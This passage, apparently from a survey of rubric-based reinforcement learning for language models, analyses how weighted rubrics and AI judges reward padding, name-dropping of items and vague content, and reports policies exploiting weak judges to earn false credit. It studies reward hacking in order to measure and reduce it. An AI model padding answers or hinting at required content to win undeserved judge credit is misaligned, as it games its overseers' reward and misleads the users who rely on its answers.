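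The most important assumption is that $a$ and $b$ are probabilities per criterion. The figure of 10.5 mostly reflects how many more chances a sentence has to gain credit than to lose it. In a rubric of 26 equally weighted criteria, these shares would give about 23 presence criteria and 2 avoidance criteria. If a sentence could affect only one criterion of each kind, and the two had equal weights, adding it would lower the expected score whenever it was more likely to lose credit than to gain it.

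Adding sentences looks like an even better bet without the assumption of a blank start. Mahmoud and colleagues' starting model met 27.6% of the presence weight and 51.6% of the avoidance weight. It had already lost nearly half of the avoidance weight, while almost three quarters of the presence weight was still available, so the break-even ratio rises to about 14.7. Over training, presence rose to 42.5% and avoidance fell to 49.6%, which added 13.4 points to total reward and subtracted 0.2. If the policy had broken every remaining avoidance criterion, it would have lost 4.4 points and still finished well ahead. These figures are consistent with this arithmetic, but they don't establish that added sentences caused either change.

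### Whether faults can be listed

Mahmoud and colleagues doubt that writing more avoidance criteria can do much to fix this. They think a rubric writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a response should contain, but will find it much harder to list all the ways an answer can mislead, ramble or be subtly wrong.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because one general criterion can cover faults that nobody foresaw. Ryu and colleagues wrote two such criteria for use with any prompt. The first requires every part of the response to be necessary, with no repetition or padding. The second requires that "every claim is correct and supported, with nothing fabricated, misleading, or overconfident". Together they cover most of the faults on Mahmoud and colleagues' list.

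A general criterion still has less effect on the reward than a list would, partly because of dilution. The RubricHub sample that Mahmoud and colleagues classified has 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. If all have the same weight, a general criterion such as "no false claims" controls less than 4% of the reward, and a response that fails it can make up the loss by including one more fact from the list. Dilution also occurs with implicit aggregation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) derives a "criterion dilution" result in which each criterion has less influence on the judge's overall verdict as the rubric grows.

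A rubric writer can reverse dilution, though, by raising the diluted criterion's weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a general criterion that asks whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. The researchers had grouped the checklist into two to five broad dimensions, and they gave this criterion a weight equal to the average total weight of a dimension, which is between a sixth and a third of the new total.

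The other weakness is that the verdict is yes or no, and more weight doesn't fix that. A response with five false claims fails "no false claims" just as a response with one does, so errors after the first add no further deduction. Ten facts listed in the rubric, by contrast, can earn ten separate credits.

The effect grows with length. Suppose, for illustration, that each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others:

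| Sentences in the response | Chance that all are correct | Chance that one more sentence adds the first error | Groups of eight in which every response has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3.0% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.8% | 3% |
| 40 | 13% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 80 | 2% | 0.08% | 88% |

The third column shows the risk that an added sentence triggers the deduction. If "no false claims" has the same weight as each presence criterion, the twenty-first sentence is worth adding when its chance of meeting a new presence criterion is above 1.8%. For the eighty-first sentence, a chance of 0.1% is enough, so the deduction is the weakest deterrent in long responses, where it is most needed.

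Rubric writers could reduce this problem by splitting the general criterion by subject, with one item for false claims about doses and another for false claims about warning signs, for example. Errors in each area would then be penalized separately, and nobody would have to predict specific errors. Ryu and colleagues go further and have the judge check each sentence for necessity and correctness. If a response has 20 sentences, all necessary, one incorrect sentence lowers precision by 5 points and five lower it by 25. In training, their two general criteria made little difference on their own. Precision was 27.6% with them and 25.5% without them, compared with 46.6% for the starting model.

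### Criteria on which every response agrees

The last column of the table points to a more general limit. When the judge gives every response in a group the same verdict on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO subtracts it with the mean. *CompoWorld* (2026), on training general-purpose agents, shows this by splitting the GRPO update into one term per criterion. Leaving out shared scaling factors, criterion $j$ contributes

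$$w_j\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(s_{ij}-p_j)\,z_i,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the verdict on response $i$, $p_j$ is the share of the group's $G$ responses that meet the criterion, and $z_i$ is the change to the policy that would make response $i$ more likely. If all responses fail, or all pass, every bracket is zero. No weight can help, since it only multiplies zero. (The clipped formula is once more an exception, because a penalty that all responses incur can push some of them to the lower limit and erase the differences between them.)

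Criteria often fail to distinguish between responses. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs while a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics. In 25% of the pairs no response satisfied the criterion, and in 36% every response did. About 61% of the judge's verdicts therefore had no effect on the update.

Training can push only weakly toward a criterion the policy rarely meets, even if that criterion has a high weight. This partly answers what the compensation argument leaves open about the optimizer. Suppose the policy gives the urgent-care warning, which has a weight of 5, in 2% of its responses and mentions fluids, which has a weight of 1, in half. About 85% of groups of eight responses will then contain no warning at all. In a simple model where training can adjust the chance of meeting each criterion separately, the average push toward a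 criterion is proportional to $w\,p(1-p)$, where $w$ is its weight and $p$ is the chance that a response meets it. That is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.1, for the warning and 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for fluids, so training pushes about two and a half times as hard toward fluids. This push fades as nearly all responses come to mention fluids, so the model predicts that the policy will learn to mention fluids first, but not whether it will later learn to give the warning.

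Drawing more samples helps only a little. *RuACT* took criteria that none of eight responses from the untrained model had met and drew further responses. At least one met the criterion in 17% of cases with 32 further responses, and in 21% with 64. But the model was able to meet these criteria when prompted. Writing the criterion into the prompt raised the share of responses that met it from 1% to 91%.

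Criteria that every response meets can hide real differences. *RuACT* had a separate judge score the responses on a continuous scale for each such criterion, and the scores varied in 71% of cases. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) notes that rewards may barely vary either because the responses are alike or because the rubric is too coarse to separate them. A finer rubric helps only in the second case.

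For avoidance criteria, agreement usually means that no response has the fault. If the policy recommends aspirin in 2% of its responses, the criterion against it has no effect in 85% of groups of eight. In the rest, it lowers the reward for the responses that recommend aspirin. This is reasonable for a safeguard, but a yes-or-no criterion doesn't help when every response has the fault. If all eight responses are padded, a criterion against padding lowers all eight rewards equally, so the update doesn't favor the least padded one.

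## What existing rubrics contain and what they pay for

The break-even figures in the last section depend on how a rubric's weight is divided between presence and avoidance criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this division by having a language model classify 12,956 RubricHub criteria by what the judge has to check. They did the same for HealthBench. The table gives each category's share of the total weight.

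| What the criterion checks | Example | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Lists several items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| States a particular fact | Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Gives a safety warning | Advises seeing a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 18.6% |
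| Has a certain style | Uses clear, jargon-free language | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| All presence | | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Contains no false statements | No medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Respects a constraint | Does not fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| All avoidance | | 8.6% | 22.5% |

The remaining 1.1% and 1.4% fit no category. The published examples are nearly all medical, so the shares may be different for other subjects.

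Presence criteria can also test accuracy. About half of RubricHub's weight is on particular facts, which a response must state correctly to earn credit, at least if the judge is careful. Only 3.3% is on criteria that just require mentioning a topic. But a criterion on one fact leaves the response's other claims unchecked, as in the earlier creatinine example.

### How far to trust the classification

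Mahmoud and colleagues don't name the model that classified the criteria or report how often people agreed with its labels, and some of their examples look misclassified. A HealthBench criterion about the overlap between venous dermatitis and other skin conditions is in the category for lists, although it calls for a single fact. Mistakes like this shift weight between the presence categories without changing their total.

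Other labeling mistakes would change the totals. "Clear, jargon-free language" counts as presence, though keeping jargon out is arguably avoidance. A criterion with two parts, such as the RubricHub item on self-care advice "without suggesting risky treatments", involves both presence and avoidance but gets only one label. Omission penalties could cause the opposite error, since their minus signs could lead to them being counted as avoidance.

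The wording of negative criteria can also mislead a model. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, warns its judge that a negative criterion may mention features of a good answer to explain where the fault comes from. The judge has to ignore those features and look only for the fault. Without that warning, a classifier could easily mistake the good features for the requirement.

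Still, only large errors would overturn the main result for RubricHub. Even if every style criterion were about avoidance, avoidance would have 19.9% of the weight. For avoidance to reach a quarter, the classifier would need to have mislabeled about 18% of the presence weight. The 22.5% for HealthBench is less certain because HealthBench has negative weights, and any that penalize omissions may have inflated the figure.

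### Pitfalls are not all avoidance

Gunjal and colleagues published counts for their two collections by label. Pitfalls make up 13.1% of the medical criteria and 14.5% of the science criteria. These are shares of the number of criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of weight above, but the counts for all four labels make it possible to convert them:

| Pitfalls as a share of | Medical | Science |
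|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Total weight, on the published scale | 4–9% | 4–10% |
| Total weight, as used in training | 16% | 18% |

The published scale gives a range because each label except "essential" allows two weights. On either scale, signs are ignored.

None of these numbers measures the share of the rubrics that rewards avoidance, because the counts don't separate pitfalls about bad recommendations from pitfalls about omissions. Some criteria outside the pitfalls also reward avoidance. For example, the instructions for writing medical rubrics suggest an optional criterion for answers that are concise and free of unnecessary detail.

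The bicarbonate rubric shows how far off a count of pitfalls can be. It has two essential items worth 5 points each, three important ones worth 4, 3 and 3, an optional one worth 2, and a pitfall worth −1. Ignoring the sign, the pitfall has 1 of 23 points, or 4%. With the weights used in training, the total is

$$2(1.0)+3(0.7)+0.3+0.9=5.3,$$

and the pitfall has 0.9 of it, or 17%. It looks as if the change of scale quadrupled the weight on avoidance. But this pitfall applies to a response that fails to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection, so it is an omission penalty, and avoidance has a share of zero on both scales. A hurried reader could get this wrong for several reasons: the label is "Pitfall", the weight is negative, and the item's title is "Avoid Overcorrection Risk".

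A response that recommends giving the patient the full calculated dose of 780 mEq, instead of the reference answer's 150 or so, misses the credit for the safe dose, but no criterion deducts points for the unsafe one. The response can avoid the pitfall by adding a sentence about overcorrection without changing the dose. It can still earn 10 of the 22 positive points for using the right formula, interpreting the base deficit and citing the patient's data.

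The boric acid rubric has the same mix of labels, so its pitfall also carries 0.9 of the total weight of 5.3 in training. That pitfall is about a mistaken assumption, so it is genuine avoidance. The two rubrics therefore have the same label counts but avoidance shares of 0% and 17%.

### Benchmarks written by experts

Other expert-written rubrics pose the same classification problem. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, with weights from −10 to 10. One negative criterion is clearly about avoidance, since it penalizes a response for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. But the weights from −7 to −4 cover "Significant errors or omissions", so counting the negative weights in the paper's chart of weight frequencies would again mix avoidance criteria with omission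 penalties.

Criteria with positive weights can also reward avoidance. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 expert criteria for 101 prompts that ask an AI agent for a research report. Negative weights, down to −5, penalize faults such as factual errors, irrelevance and verbosity. However, the paper gives leaving out a topic at the user's request as an example of following instructions, so this kind of avoidance is stated as something done right.

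Most criteria in *ResearchRubrics* concern explicit or implicit requirements. An implicit requirement is something a well-informed reader would expect without asking for it, such as the side effects or cost of a treatment. Rewarding it is often reasonable, but a policy trained on such criteria would earn more reward by guessing what else the rubric might include.

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, weights criteria from −3 to +3 and includes a level for unhelpful tangents. The scale is symmetric, but that doesn't show how often the rubric writers used each half. ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 research questions, has a simpler score. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the proportion of about 7.5 criteria that an answer satisfies, and as a measure of completeness.

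Longer reports tended to score higher on *ResearchRubrics*, but the relationship was modest. The correlations were about 0.24 to 0.28 for the agents from Google and OpenAI, so length accounts for 6–8% of the variation in scores. Sharma and colleagues think this mostly reflects real information in the longer reports, but they can't rule out that the judges favor length even when checking one criterion at a time. They also report that Google's agent produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy and Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy, or about 21 wrong citations against 3. Google's agent still had the higher rubric score, 67.7% against 56.6%. The two agents differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the extra citations raised the score. Testing that would require changing only the citations in an answer.

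### Editing answers to see what the reward pays for

One medical training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric divides 233 points among 32 criteria. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has already said, earns 8. For one experiment, the researchers also sorted the medical criteria by importance, marking 13.5% as critical, 11.3% as duplicates, 7.2% as formatting and 2.6% as calling for needless tests.

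The weights don't show which points the starting model could earn. The edit test from the last section does, because it starts from that model's own answers. The table gives fuller results for the 300 clinical cases, in points out of 100. It covers the ordinary weighted sum and three alternatives: the same criteria in groups that count only if all their criteria are met; ProRubric, the paper's own rubrics of two to five paragraphs; and implicit aggregation.

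| Edit | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups | ProRubric | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
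| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it shows how much the score moves when only the wording changes. Naming an item is the only change that raises the weighted sum much more than the paraphrase does (95% interval 5.9 to 8.7 points). The medical rubrics have roughly 30 criteria, so a typical criterion is worth a little over 3 points, and naming an item raised the score about as much as meeting two criteria. Adding the needless test doesn't lower the weighted sum, because no criterion forbids it.

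The penalty for deleting the key recommendation is small partly because a single criterion makes up little of the total score. In the car accident rubric, even a 10-point criterion is only 4.3% of the total. Some answers may also have repeated the advice elsewhere or never earned credit for it. The three alternatives to the weighted sum do little better on this edit, deducting at most 2.2 points. They differ from the weighted sum mainly in giving less credit for names and, in two cases, in penalizing the needless test.

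### Differences between domains

The researchers repeated part of the test on 300 training prompts in each of four domains. This time they compared naming an item with adding substance, which they defined as correct, relevant material that no criterion required.

| Domain | Naming an item | Adding substance | Naming as a share of substance | Naming edits that left the reward unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
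| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% | 66 of 300 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 7% | 71 of 300 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −8% | 195 of 300 |

The effect of naming is not distinguishable from zero in writing or science. Many science criteria require work, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, and a policy can't satisfy them just by mentioning a term. The science rubrics also have only about 7.5 criteria per question, some of them negative, while those in the other domains have 27 to 32 positive criteria. With only four domains, the researchers can't tell whether the subject or the rubric's structure makes the difference.

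Adding substance raises the reward considerably everywhere, even though it goes beyond what the rubric requires. The reward doesn't reflect the drawbacks of the extra material. A separate judge checked whether each answer contained only helpful material and no repetition. Adding substance lowered the pass rate by 25 to 38 percentage points, and naming an item lowered it by 17 to 29. Position seems to matter little. In the 35 medical cases that allowed a comparison between additions of similar size, material at the end of the answer earned 41.4 points and material worked into the text earned 40.3.

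### Using the test before training

A developer should run a test like this before training on a new rubric, because it takes much less grading than a training run and can expose a bad incentive while the rubric is still easy to change. Six edits to each of 300 answers, plus the originals, make 2,100 responses to grade, while one training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 153,600 (300 steps with 512 responses each). The test has to use the same judge and reward formula as the planned run and include a paraphrase for comparison. If deleting the most important advice changes the reward no more than rewording does, the developer should find out why before training.

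A bad result doesn't identify the cause. If a bare name earns credit, the criterion may require only a mention, or the judge may be accepting a mention where the criterion requires an explanation. Rewriting the criterion would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. A good result is also limited, because the test covers only the edits somebody thought to try.

The test also measures the reward near the starting model's answers. Once the policy routinely names every likely item, naming another may add no reward, and a different edit may raise the reward more. Even if an edit would raise the reward a lot, the policy may not learn to make it, because GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the policy's samples.

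The size of a reward doesn't determine whether training on it will do harm. The rubrics rewarded added substance nearly as much in writing as in medicine, but when the researchers trained policies with the weighted sum, their measure of how well answers suited the request rose in writing and fell in medicine. They suggest that writing policies may integrate new material instead of appending it, but leave the question open.

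## How reliably AI judges apply criteria

The calculations so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, but a single wrong verdict can change which response training favors. In the first worked example, one of the four answers to the feverish baby's parent asks the baby's age and mentions fluids but gives no urgent-care warning. It scores 0.4 and has an advantage of −0.2. If the judge wrongly credits it with the warning, its score rises to 0.9 and its advantage to +1.0, so training reinforces it more than the answer that does give the warning (+0.7). If the judge makes the same mistake on every response in the group, it can't reorder them, because the mistake shifts every score equally and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the mean.

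### Agreement with stronger judges and with experts

Mahmoud and colleagues measured candidate judges against a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The candidates and the panel all graded the starting model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts from RubricHub. The table compares each candidate with the panel's majority vote. "Too generous" is the share of all verdicts in which the candidate gave credit and the panel did not, and "too strict" is the reverse.

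| Judge | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | Too generous: medicine | Too generous: science | Too strict: medicine | Too strict: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
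| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95–97% of criteria. For their training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge and GPT-4o-mini, which is much cheaper to run, as the weak one.

These percentages flatter the judges, because the starting model meets only about 29% of the weight in the medical rubrics. A judge that answered "not met" every time would agree with the panel on roughly 71% of medical criteria, which is more than Qwen3-30B-A3B manages. The errors are also concentrated among the credits, which are what training reinforces. Out of 100 medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini would credit about 32, and the panel would reject about 10 of those, or a third. GPT-OSS-120B would credit about 31, and the panel would reject 5, or a sixth. (These are rough estimates, since the 29% is a share of weight,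 not of criteria, and comes from a different set of prompts.)

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the criteria experts passed and those they failed. The panel members and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, all scored between 79 and 82. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure, the strong judge is as good as the panel and the weak judge is only three to seven points behind. But the graded responses came from older GPT-4 models, so the check doesn't show how well any judge grades a policy that has trained against it.

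Other comparisons with people find judges useful but fallible. On mathematics responses from throughout a training run, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of 664 criteria. On research reports, Sharma and colleagues measured macro-F1 of 72 to 76 between judges and people, at least 12 points below the best agreement between two people. Letting judges give partial credit lowered agreement by about 20 points.

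*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three AI judges were systematically stricter than experts. The judges agreed 89–98% of the time when the experts considered a criterion unmet, but less often when the experts considered it met, probably because the judges treated partial fulfillment differently.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy when they might make the same mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

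### Wrong credit during training

A judge's error rate on the starting model's responses can understate the problem, because training reinforces whatever earns credit, even when the credit is undeserved. To track this, Mahmoud and colleagues list, every 25 training steps, the criteria that the training judge now credits but did not credit at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

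Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The medical rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. These figures are conservative because a credit is not counted if even one panel member dissents.

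The exploitation rate can rise even if the number of false credits stays steady, because genuine new credits become rare once the policy has learned the criteria it can learn. But the policy's scores suggest real harm too. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge reached 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, that policy peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

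A judge that agrees more closely with frontier models doesn't always lead to better training results. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with different judges and had three frontier models score the results. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.37 on HealthBench after training with GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.46 with Grok and 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model. Grading 1,000 tasks cost an estimated $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

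Two judges that agree almost equally well with the frontier models can have opposite effects on the policies trained with them. On the harder part of HealthBench, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 against the frontier models. Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while the policy trained with Qwen3 8B, a copy of its own starting model, ended up worse than it began. Plesner and colleagues don't establish why, but they point out that F1 counts every criterion equally on a fixed set of responses, whereas GRPO depends on weighted comparisons among responses that change during training. Agreement is still useful for ruling out very poor judges. The smallest policy fell well below its starting score when trained with LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54.

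The frontier models scored these policies with rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether a cheap judge damages qualities that the rubrics ignore.

### How judges give credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's and described the mistake in a sentence. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The table illustrates the types with made-up responses, judged against a RubricHub criterion that requires a response to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, diluting the blood.

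| Mistake | Share of cases | Response that might earn false credit | Lesson for drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." | Give each part its own verdict |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common in pregnancy." | Ask for a statement or action that is visible in the text |
| Accepts the right topic with the wrong claim | 29.4% | "Red cell mass rises more than plasma volume." | Spell out the claim and the near misses that don't count |

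The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of mistakes, and that mix barely changed during training. A stronger judge therefore still makes each kind of mistake, only less often, so better drafting of the criteria is worthwhile whichever judge a developer uses.

In 32.9% of all cases, the judge accepted one required element and overlooked that another was missing, even though the grading instructions said to reject a criterion unless the response met every part. The usual rule of one requirement per criterion seems to be the most promising safeguard, because it makes a missing element harder to overlook. But splitting a criterion also gives half the credit for half an answer, which is wrong when the parts are only useful together, like a number and its unit in a drug dose.

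*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives a real example of a judge crediting implied content. A patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Loose wording such as "considers the patient's location" encourages this mistake, so Fan and Yoon recommend "asks for the patient's location" instead.

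It is harder to keep a judge from accepting wrong claims on the right topic by rewording the criterion. The pregnancy criterion already specifies which quantity rises more, and a judge that misses that detail might also miss it in a longer description. When a criterion concerns a value or a date, a program can make the comparison instead, which avoids this problem.

### When to stop training

The exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no other judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how probable the same policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference in log-probability per token:

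$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\big].$$

The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric much as it would with it. A developer can stop training when the gap stops shrinking.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. GPT-4o-mini's own scores peaked at or near the end of training, so they gave no reason to stop. The gap works as a signal because even the starting model writes well when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel scored it 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without. But the gap tracks only success on the rubric, so it can't be used to detect harm that the rubric doesn't measure, and such harm persists even under a strong judge.

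### Whether judges handle avoidance criteria as well

Most of this evidence concerns presence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with experts included only criteria with positive weights. No published study appears to have used expert labels to compare judges' accuracy on presence and avoidance criteria, but several have tested parts of the problem.

Judges need to be told that a good response should get "not met" on a criterion with a negative weight. Li and colleagues give the judge the example of a response that correctly says smoking is unhealthy. If the judge marks the criterion "met" because the response is right, the accurate answer loses points. *LexRubric* also tells the judge whether each item is negative.

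*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, avoids the problem by wording every pitfall as a condition to satisfy. A verdict of 1 therefore always means the response did the right thing. The drawback is that this usually adds a "not" to the criterion, as when "recommends aspirin" becomes "does not recommend aspirin".

Negation also causes mistakes. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 rules for support conversations in both affirmative and negated form, with the same meaning. Six inexpensive models gave the two forms different verdicts in 12.1% of cases when the rules were in English and 14.1% when they were in Korean. At least one verdict in each of those pairs was wrong. In one case, a Korean rule said that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly stated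 that the counselor had summarized, but marked the rule as violated.

On the constructed test cases, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, always gave the same verdict to the affirmative and negated versions in English, but its verdicts differed on 3.5% of the Korean cases. It also had more room to reason, so Han and Kim don't attribute its consistency to size alone. Their test measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a model from the Claude family wrote the materials.

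*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the responses fixed. A reliable judge should reverse its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another. That judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model had written the reversed criteria. The results therefore show that a small judge can fail this way, but not how often a current one does. Still, penalizing a behavior and rewarding its opposite give identical advantages only if the judge reverses its verdict when the criterion is reversed.

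How hard a criterion is to judge may depend less on whether it is positive or negative than on whether it names something the judge can look for. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarizing it. Some notes had a fact removed, and others had content added or altered. Eight judge designs each scored the faulty note and a correct version. The faulty note scored lower 79–94% of the time when content was added or altered, depending on the design, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was removed, where chance is 50%.

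*AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests that language models struggle with questions like "Is anything missing?" because their attention mechanism focuses on text that is there, and an omission leaves no text to examine. The most effective remedy Fox and colleagues found was to list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. Their two versions of this method caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of correct notes.

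This gives some reason to think judges can apply specific avoidance criteria, such as a penalty for recommending aspirin. The recommendation is visible in the response, like the added content that judges found fairly easily. It's less clear that judges can apply broad criteria against padding or irrelevance. An omission penalty such as "does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection" at least specifies what to look for, unlike "omits important information."

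Verbosity seems particularly hard for AI judges to assess. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of 100 synthetic chatbot responses. It identified 70% of those labeled too brief but only 14% of those labeled too verbose. This is one judge on a small dataset, but a judge with that weakness would rarely apply the penalty for a criterion like "Is overly verbose".

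Ryu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they chose a judge for their training runs. They compared five candidates with three frontier models on 40 medical responses. The model they selected, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a correlation with the frontier models of 0.70 on whether a sentence was correct but only 0.53 on whether it was necessary. The other candidates' correlations on necessity ranged from 0.35 to 0.58, though one of them, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, did slightly better on necessity than on correctness.

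To make judgments of necessity more reliable, Ryu and colleagues have the judge identify which presence criteria each sentence helps to meet, and they count sentences that contribute too little as unnecessary. In a test on 723 sentences, removing 40% of the text, starting with the sentences this method marked as unnecessary, caused almost no loss of coverage. When they instead removed sentences that a judge had directly called unnecessary, coverage fell steadily from the start. But the method can mark a useful sentence as unnecessary if no criterion in the rubric covers it.

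### Requiring evidence for credit

Small changes to the grading procedure have had modest effects. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison with experts, grading each criterion separately instead of all at once changed agreement by less than 1.5 points. Rao and Callison-Burch added five graded examples to the instructions for marking chemistry exams, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. In Han and Kim's tests with English rules, asking for an explanation before the verdict raised agreement between models from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.78. But a judge can explain the evidence correctly and still return the wrong verdict, as the summarizing example shows.

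Fan and Yoon use the term *vacuous credit* for a high score on a criterion when the required information or action is entirely absent. To measure it, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of credit by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. Some of the original responses may never have contained the required content, leaving nothing relevant to delete, but their original credit was also unjustified.

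In *MetaRubric*, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion, and the lowest becomes the credit:

$$\text{credit}=\min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support}).$$

Satisfaction measures whether the response fulfills the requirement, coverage measures whether it contains the required information or action, and support measures whether the evidence backs it up. A response that notes regional differences but never asks where the patient lives should get 0 for coverage, and so no credit, even if the judge scores satisfaction generously. A response that gives the wrong sample size for a study covers the topic but fails on satisfaction.

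The same judge gives all three scores, so it could make the same mistake in each. Fan and Yoon therefore add a reward from a second, smaller model, which answers multiple-choice questions about the required facts using only the response. They discard any question that this model can answer without the response. A policy that hints at a fact earns this reward only if the hint is clear enough for the smaller model to pick the right option.

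Policies trained this way scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO policies on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions, and gained about 2.5 to 3 points on the hard part of HealthBench. The method also revises criteria, adjusts weights and trains on altered versions of each prompt, so these gains don't isolate the effect of requiring evidence. Fan and Yoon mention randomly removing criteria during training as another defense, though this changes the rubric rather than the judge.

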